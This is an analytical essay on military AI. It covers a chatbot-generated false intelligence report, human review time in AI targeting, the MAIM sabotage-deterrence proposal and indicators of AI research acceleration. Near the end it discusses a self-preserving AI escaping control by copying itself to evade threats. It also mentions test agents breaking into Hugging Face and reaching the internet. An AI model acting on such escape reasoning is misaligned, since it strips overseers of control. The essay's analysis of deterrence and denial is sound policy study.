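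The Pentagon could settle much of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. However, it delayed its review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had still not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Military Times reports that one question became central to the inquiries: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

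### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN revealed that a false report about a Chinese ship had circulated across the US military that spring (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the false report, the ship was in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, a format that apparently made the chatbot's guess look like ordinary analysis.

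Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that the report had been produced with AI, and called off the interception. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which one source calls the intelligence report "entirely false" and says it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's judgement, since boarding a ship need not lead to one. CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not learn what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

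When a danger is rare, even a good tool produces many false alarms. In a hypothetical case, one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot recognises 99% of such ships but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would probably flag the ship with nuclear parts, but also about 100 without them, so only about 1% of flagged ships would be carrying the parts. Even if the analyst had good reason to suspect this ship, and that raised the starting odds to one in 100, a flag would still be wrong half the time. An alarming answer therefore needs confirmation from a source the chatbot did not use.

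This problem grows as more people use AI for analysis. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy promised to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. If a thousand analysts each ask about ten ships, they produce as many false alarms as one analyst who screens 10,000. Schuler says different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Requiring every report to identify any passage written by AI would take little effort, and would have given readers of the report in this case a reason to check the evidence sooner.

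### Whether speed brought success

Arquilla's *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026), written while the bombing was still going on, argues that AI-aided bombing failed in Iran for the same reason that earlier bombing failed. The US Air Force has long hoped to win wars by attacking an enemy's homeland, but Arquilla finds few cases where this worked. American aircraft dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, and the United States still lost. In 2001 the Taliban held out through weeks of bombing and fell only after the aircraft switched to supporting local fighters on the ground. AI lets an air force hit targets faster, but Arquilla argues that it does nothing to make an enemy government give in. The Stimson Center similarly called the failure to obtain Iran's unconditional surrender easily predictable.

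Arquilla does not object to military AI in general. In the Noema essay, he praises its use in maintenance, supply and drones that support troops, and he considers Ukraine's partly autonomous drones a real advance.

The strongest opposing case starts with what the strikes achieved. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event called their pace unmatched and thought it had shown other militaries how useful such AI systems are. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said at the same event that Iran had given up the conventional fight from the start because it knew it would lose. Just Security argues that it is a mistake to credit or blame air power alone, since naval attacks, a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy were also used against Iran.

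That last objection is good and weakens both sides. If the blockade and diplomacy shaped the result, a disappointing outcome does not prove that the bombing failed, and a good one would not have proved that Maven worked. There was also no slower campaign to compare this one with. American air power far exceeded Iran's before Maven existed, so Iran's reluctance to fight it head-on is poor evidence of AI's value. Arquilla's history has a related weakness. If bombing of this kind rarely works, with or without AI, we learn little about AI from one more failure.

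The war is evidence against the hope that more speed would make up for a doubtful strategy. According to the National Security Journal, leaders who want quick results attack the most valuable targets first, so each later strike achieves less. Suppose every thousand strikes achieves 80% as much as the thousand before. Then the first 5,000 of 13,000 strikes produce about 71% of the total effect, and doubling the campaign to 26,000 would add less than 6%. The 80% is invented, but any steady decline gives the same pattern. Meanwhile, Iran's retaliation was rapidly using up American and Israeli stocks of interceptor missiles, which faster targeting could not replace.

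In *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, Gary Marcus reports a diplomat's similar view that AI was useful for operations but not for strategy. But the diplomat only presumed that Washington had used AI for strategy, so the remark is not evidence that AI gave bad strategic advice.

Fast targeting matters most against targets that move. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes of firing, before an air force that takes an hour to approve a strike can hit it. Speed matters less against buildings because they stay in place. Attackers have a reason to hit many buildings at once on the first day, before the enemy can empty them, but they can check those targets during the weeks of preparation.

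The weaker side can also gain some of this speed. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user of Claude who was building software to identify and track American naval forces from public information. The user collected ships' transponder identifiers and information about military personnel, and looked for flaws in ships' satellite terminals. Anthropic found this user because the model ran on its own service, and it would not have been able to see the same work done on a downloaded model.

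### How much time a human check gets

If 20 reviewers split 1,000 targets and worked for 24 hours without a break, they would have just under 29 minutes for each target (20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes in total). If each worked only eight hours, they would have under 10 minutes per target. The table repeats this calculation for the other reported rates and for 1,000 targets an hour, a goal that Arquilla attributes to the Air Force. The team size of 20 is an assumption because the Pentagon has not published the real number.

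| Pace | Targets a day | Minutes per target, no rest | Minutes per target, eight-hour shifts | Reviewers needed for one-hour checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 29 | 10 | 125 |
| Opening weeks, per Arquilla | 500 | 58 | 19 | 63 |
| Average over 38 days | 340 | 85 | 28 | 43 |
| Air Force goal | 24,000 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3,000 |

Arquilla gives a much more alarming figure of just under three minutes for each target at 500 a day. That is the average gap between targets, which equals the review time only if a single team reviews them one after another. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have 20 times as long for each target. The objection to the hourly goal still holds, because even 20 people working without rest would have only 72 seconds for each strike.

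Trained reviewers are scarce. According to The Decoder, Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. Training a hundred targeting officers takes longer than the months an armed force needs to buy computing power. Shanahan also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

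More time also helps less than the table suggests. Suppose one record in 200 is dangerously wrong, and each of the 20 reviewers handles 50 targets on the first day. Those 1,000 targets would include five bad records. At that pace, each reviewer would meet a bad record about once every four days, and a tired officer who has just approved 199 sound proposals may barely read the next one. Reviewers who catch 80% of the bad records would let one through each day, and reviewers who catch half would let through two or three. If better software then halved the error rate while the pace rose fourfold, the number of bad strikes would double.

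More time also doesn't help an officer who checks a target against the same database that produced it. In Minab, a recent picture of the site would have helped more than another hour with the old record, and Arquilla faults the people in the loop for not checking such a picture. Software could compare the record for every target with a recent picture and send people only the mismatches. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts would have more than three hours for each. AI could therefore make human control easier as well as harder, provided that commanders let the flagged targets wait. They may find that difficult. Noah Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), describes commanders under growing pressure to create targets more quickly.

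The phrase "human in the loop" can describe anything from a three-hour review with a fresh satellite image to a 72-second review with an old file. A government that promises human control should have to state how long reviewers have, what independent evidence they see, and how often they reject a proposal. If they almost never reject one, either the proposals are extremely good or nobody is really checking them.

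Other armed forces are adopting similar systems. NATO tested its own Maven system extensively across its operational headquarters before declaring it fully operational in August 2026. According to Military Strategy Magazine, some 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. Such exercises would be a good place to plant outdated records and false reports and count how many the staff catch as the pace rises.

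## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening their AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that states could deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

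A government that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance would start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally hostilities unrelated to AI. A rival that expected this response would hold back. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors.

The idea of using force against data centres predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, with members willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Unlike that ban, MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty. Unlike in nuclear deterrence, the attack comes before the feared event. The proposal has four premises: a lead in AI can become decisive, rivals can detect this in advance, sabotage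 works, and escalation stays limited.

### Whether a lead can become decisive

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning behind the first premise. Once AI does most AI research, each generation builds the next one faster, so even a small lead grows. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, put more weight on how fast the leader could develop and field new weapons than on any single weapon.

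Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a gap will open. They estimate that China is about six months behind the United States, and think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of the proposal commented on their article that a short lead could matter much more if progress sped up. A six-month lead makes a country 1.4 times as capable as its rival if AI capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate the argument. The commenter also counts stealing a model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap.

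The models that fell short of human researchers in Epoch AI's October 2026 test were probably not ready to run a recursion, but their results are weak evidence about the next generation.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, considers the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. The country leading in AGI would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Destroying them before launch would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. If 1,000 steps each had a 99.9% chance of working and all were essential, the whole attack would succeed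 only 37% of the time.

The rival can also make the task harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or hiding small nuclear bombs in the leader's country, where missile defence is useless against them. Even if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and an AI-driven economic boom would not change that.

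Fearon's argument is convincing about a sudden, complete victory but less so about the transition, because some of these countermeasures take years and others are frightening. A government that hid bombs in a rival's cities might restore deterrence, but it could also start a war if someone found them. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers.

A lead could still bring large advantages. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, from August 2026, offers a framework for analysing how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Fearon describes some possibilities. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The largest military gain may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more productive, though that increase depends more on politics and organisation than on the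 AI. Both countries could lose if AGI helped small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroyed public trust.

Other contributors to the collection disagree about the risks of moving fast. Miles Brundage expects a race to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But competition gives both sides reasons to hide their progress, so a fast race could easily be secretive too.

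Some analysts reject the idea that the AI race has a finish line. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and that AI will spread faster because software is easy to copy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon to put AI to use across a country, which is close to Horowitz's older point about adoption. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country should be scored on its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that leads the race but is reckless could fall behind. The history of weapons is weaker evidence if AI begins to speed up AI research, because a copy of last year's model would then be worth much less.

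What governments believe may matter more for deterrence than who is right. Karl Mueller, also in the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on their expectations. A government could attack to prevent a decisive lead that its rival would never have gained.

### Seeing the project in time

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the main objection to MAIM. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

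Developers have trouble seeing it themselves. According to MIRI, developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and later training or new tools can improve a finished model in ways they did not foresee. The change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them may also be gradual, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. OpenAI took weeks to understand that its own agents were reaching the internet during tests, which gives little reason to think a foreign intelligence service would do better from outside.

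Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The point about vague thresholds is fair, but a recursion might be harder to recognize than a power cut, because it could look like an ordinary busy month at an AI company.

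Inspections would help, and under the proposal the threat of sabotage is supposed to push states into accepting them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs a believable threat to get inspections but can't know when to carry out that threat without them. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already see, such as other data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to call that blackmail.

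### Whether sabotage stops a project

Frontier AI is currently an easy target. Hendrycks and Khoja note that its data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that the supply of advanced chips passes through a few fragile points. A company that fixed these weaknesses would fall behind competitors that did not.

There is good evidence that a capable state could delay a rival's AI project, but stopping one is harder because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can return to a version from before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI also reports that in two tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects,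 which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. Two exercises are a small sample, and their results depend on what the designers assumed about sabotage.

Threatening to delay a rival's AI project may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth 100 to the leader and that sabotage costs it 20 in wasted investment. The leader then gains on average by racing unless sabotage works more than five times in six. If sabotage works only half the time, the loss would have to reach 100 to deter the leader, which is more than a broken data centre costs.

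The saboteur would then have to threaten something else the leader values. Deterrence theorists would call this a shift from denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. MIRI warns that punishment carries a much higher risk of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. It could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. A rival that hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions.

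But a government that treats better security as a sign of aggression will sometimes be wrong, because a company may harden its systems for innocent reasons. The original proposal warns that terrorists and criminals could misuse powerful AI, and the security measures that keep them from stealing a model also obstruct foreign intelligence services.

### Keeping escalation limited

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Without less extreme options, rivals would find it harder to escalate gradually.

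Even the lower rungs of the escalation ladder may not be safe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than test that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague warnings work. If they are right, it should also deter China from sabotaging American data centres, which is a problem for MAIM because it relies on China's threat of sabotage being credible.

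Most governments now regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes, and they describe sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that agreed escalation steps, frequent talks and inspections should reduce those dangers.

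That defence is reasonable for the talks and inspections, which hardly anyone opposes, but it doesn't show that announcing a policy of sabotage makes war less likely than staying silent would. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compared the policy to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. One case proves little, but this one is some evidence against expecting escalation to stay limited.

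### When an attack pays

Whether a weaker state should attack depends heavily on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. In one, AI improves gradually as developers add resources. In the other, it improves abruptly, and a small lead may bring a decisive advantage. They imagine a country that leads in AI and a rival that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal, and the follower can attack the leader's AI or wait.

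They assign no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Attacking costs the follower 40, including the leader's retaliation. Waiting costs it 10 if gains are gradual and 100 if they are abrupt. If p is the probability of abrupt gains, the average cost of waiting is

W = 10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 90p

If an attack is certain to work, the follower does better by attacking than by waiting when W is greater than 40, that is, when p is above one third. If the attack might fail, let s be its chance of success. A follower whose attack fails loses 40 and still suffers whatever it would have lost by waiting, so the average loss from attacking is 40 + (1 − s)W. That is less than W only when sW is greater than 40.

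| Chance that the attack works | Attack pays if the chance of abrupt gains is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 75% | 48% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 40% or less | Never |

If a successful attack only delays the leader, the follower may have to attack again. Two attacks mean a loss of 80, which is still less than 100. Three mean a loss of 120, so a follower that expects to need three should wait even if it is sure that abrupt gains are coming.

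Misjudging the other side's beliefs is a serious danger here. Suppose both governments are certain that an attack would work. The leader puts the chance of abrupt gains at 20% and, assuming the follower agrees, concludes that nobody has a reason to attack. The follower puts the chance at 50%, which does give it a reason. The leader is then taken by surprise, even though both governments reasoned correctly from their own estimates.

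"Spiky AI," as Pruet and colleagues call it, falls between the two extremes. A jump in hacking ability alone might do the follower only modest harm. But because a model's abilities tend to improve together, the follower could reasonably take it as a sign that larger jumps are near. The jump would also help the leader defend its computers, so the follower might decide to attack before its chance of success fell any further.

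The table shows a conflict in the MAIM proposal. Its supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage is believable, but vulnerability also means the follower needs much less fear to find an attack worthwhile. No attack happens if the leader believes the threat and holds back, but if the leader thinks the follower is bluffing, vulnerable data centres make war more likely. Resilient data centres discourage an attack whatever the leader believes, though they also leave the leader freer to race.

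Several analysts at RAND prefer resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry better able to survive disruption. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. A country can also make itself less afraid of losing the race. If secure nuclear forces halved the follower's loss from abrupt gains, from 100 to 50, even an attack that was certain to work would be worthwhile only if p was above 75%. This seems a better use of money than preparing to bomb data centres, because it helps even if the fear of a decisive lead is mistaken.

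However, resilience does not slow a dangerous project. MIRI, which wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, would move the red line back to chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would make the threat clearer but delay many useful kinds of AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are too alike for ordinary arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. That might reduce false alarms, but a recursion could still run on civilian hardware.

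### Disabled responses, hidden attackers and unclear red lines

Generous and colleagues, the Los Alamos researchers, describe several ways in which AI could undermine deterrence more generally. For example, an enemy might find a breakthrough that stops the United States from responding to an attack at all. Fearon's argument suggests that this would be very hard against a varied nuclear force, though AI could weaken one part of the force faster than engineers could repair it.

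An attack might also be impossible to trace. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and laboratories can analyse the debris of a nuclear explosion. A cyberattack, or a biological weapon that takes a long time to cause symptoms, leaves much weaker evidence, and AI could produce false evidence to frame someone else. If the chance of identifying an attacker falls from 95% to 20%, the threatened punishment has to be almost five times as severe to have the same average effect. Few governments would believe such a severe threat in response to a smaller attack.

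Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM avoids this problem because sabotage ruins a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. They are right about the damage, but they also want early acts of sabotage to work as warnings, and an anonymous warning is easy to misread. The victim might think its equipment had failed, or blame the wrong country. A third state could even sabotage a data centre in one of two rival states, hoping to start a war between them.

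The red lines around data centres are unclear too. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, and whether AI companies and their scientists become lawful targets when an army uses their models. These questions matter in practice because one data centre may run a hospital's software, a bank's chatbot and a military planning tool. The Los Alamos researchers recommend international norms on such targets and measures to build confidence between rivals, but admit that these are imperfect.

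### Deterring an AI that nobody controls

The remaining case Generous and colleagues consider is an AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to behave this way. Sanctions, lawsuits and even force might lose their effect once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. In places they suggest only that deterrence might fail, but they also state flatly that such an AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation". They acknowledge that such an AI may be unlikely in the near term.

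The flat statement goes too far. An AI that wants to preserve itself has something to lose, and if it needs electricity and chips, people can cut them off. MIRI notes that deterrence requires only an opponent that weighs costs and benefits, not a perfectly rational one. An AI able to plan its own survival would surely do that.

The main difficulty in deterring an escaped AI is making a threat that it would believe, with demands it could meet. A threat works only if the AI would be safe once it obeyed. Most governments would want to delete it however well it behaved, so it would gain nothing by obeying. An AI that had copied itself would be even harder to threaten. If there were 100 copies and investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they would have only a 0.6% chance of finding them all. An AI that cared only whether some copy survived could ignore nearly any threat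 to a single machine.

Denial is more promising because it doesn't depend on fear. Secure networks, checks on who rents large amounts of computing power and the ability to shut down a data centre quickly would make an escape less likely to succeed. These measures would work whether or not an AI weighs its chances, including against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, which were only trying to pass a test. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought that expects superintelligence to overcome any such barrier. If that is right, denial has to come before anyone builds the system.

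MAIM is most convincing at that stage, because governments and companies are still in charge and can be threatened in the ordinary way. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would have reason to oppose a recursion, because an AI that escaped would endanger them too. Rivals could therefore share an interest in stopping a recursion, although each would still be tempted to believe that its own project was the safe one.

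Generous and colleagues want governments to prepare for failure as well. They recommend disciplined monitoring, including the use of a computer cut off from all networks to study uncontrolled AI, and emergency teams with resources already in place. They also want more secrecy about how to detect and stop AI misbehaviour, because developers train AI on public writing about these methods. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an enemy the war plans. But secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from finding flaws in the methods.

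## What planners would need to track

A government needs to know how advanced a rival's AI project is, whether it wants to threaten the project or withstand the consequences. Nobody has built a complete warning system for this. Pruet and colleagues listed twelve technical questions that such a system would have to answer. None of the senior security officials they had interviewed was confident of predicting what AI would do. Shanahan, the retired general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

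The table is a useful start, but an AI developer wrote it. Pruet and colleagues want the AI laboratories to supply many of the answers. None of their questions covers a laboratory that refuses its government's terms, although Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over that within weeks. They also set aside drones and other narrow systems. The table below turns some of their questions into things a planner could measure.

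| Question | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| When will AI speed up militarily useful science? | Length of the tasks agents finish; AI's part in AI research |
| How far will inference compute shape military advantage? | Output a country's computers can sustain; time needed to redirect them |
| How much computing does a dangerous capability take? | Lag of cheaper, copied and freely downloadable models |
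| Will AI speed up decisions in complex operations? | Work that military staffs actually hand over to AI |
| Will AI make discoveries in data centres that outsiders can't observe? | Very little |

### Programming

The best-known indicator is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

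METR's original data showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the best models of December 2026 would have a horizon of about 37 hours. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

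*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, covers longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to progress on judgement.

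A 50% success rate is also too low for most military uses. METR's curve gives a success rate of roughly 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is 16 hours and the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth that long, the curve predicts 99% success only on tasks under five minutes. METR has too few short tasks to measure 99% reliability properly, so a ministry that needs that level of reliability would have to run its own tests.

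Real projects are a useful check. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. Both projects were rewrites, so the engineers could compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's, which a team writing the first software for a new weapon could not do. Companies are also more likely to publicise projects that worked.

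The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A planner who had tested only the last two would have underestimated the best agent's score by about half. However, the newest figure comes from the company selling the model, and the freelance projects don't involve an adversary trying to sabotage the work, as national security tasks can.

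Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

### AI's part in AI research

If AI starts to do most AI research, every other indicator could change faster, so planners have the most reason to want early warning of that shift. One candidate indicator is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text, the first task developers train it on. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

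OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in November and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The figures cover 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR researchers found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next fragment of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and at an annual rate of about 17% afterward.

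AI may have caused the bend in the line, but the bend may instead reflect one company catching up. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, in a model that appeared around March. Other developers' curves should help to settle the question, since a general acceleration would bend them too. Anthropic's chief scientist has now published that company's curve (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

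Kaplan also notes that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A government that tracked only loss would have missed that jump. And if developers agreed to limit loss, they would have a reason to put more effort into the second stage.

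Capabilities can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people designed to work through a problem before answering.

METR tried to measure AI's contribution more directly by examining Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. A year's progress at the earlier rate would take about nine months at the bottom of that range and four at the top. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)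 discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own work had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The companies may differ, or people in the same company may mean different things by "significant".

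Researchers' own estimates are no firmer. In July, METR (2026) cited estimates of a fourfold productivity gain, from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, and a twofold gain, from a METR study, and noted that both reports included strong cautions about such claims. Even if the fourfold estimate is right, it applies to the researchers and not to their training runs, so the laboratory overall would speed up by less.

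A foreign intelligence service can't see most of this. It could watch for indirect signs, such as a laboratory that stops hiring researchers while its computing budget grows, or one that stops releasing its best models. Both signs also have innocent explanations.

### Machines in the physical world

For drones and robots, planners would want to know how many a rival has in service and how often a person has to step in outside of testing. Fleet sizes are partly public. The US Air Force, for example, announces how many collaborative combat aircraft it plans to buy, and analysts can count airframes on a runway in satellite images. Data on how often people step in is mostly secret or was never collected, even for the war in Ukraine.

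A short perfect record, like the X-62A's, is weak evidence of reliability. After n flights without a failure, a planner can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 consecutive flights without a failure, all with the same software and in combat-like conditions. A planner watching a rival would learn more from how often its uncrewed aircraft fly in bad weather and under jamming than from how many appear at a parade.

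### Computing power and how fast a country can redirect it

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens from models of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose until that capacity is ready. Nobody publishes either figure. Pruet and colleagues offer only a rough estimate that American AI chips could produce several times the text of all books ever written in a single day.

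A country can have more AI capacity than a rival but be slower to put it to government use. Suppose Alvia can produce 100 trillion tokens a day and Borea only 20 trillion. Alvia's chips belong to dozens of private companies, so its government needs 60 days to sign contracts, clear staff and move secret data. It then gets 40% of the capacity, or 40 trillion tokens a day. Borea's government runs most of its data centres and can take control of 80% of them in 5 days, which gives it 16 trillion tokens a day. If a government gets r tokens a day after a delay of L days, its total output by day T is r × (T − L).

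| Days after the decision | Alvia's total (trillion tokens) | Borea's total (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 400 |
| 60 | 0 | 880 |
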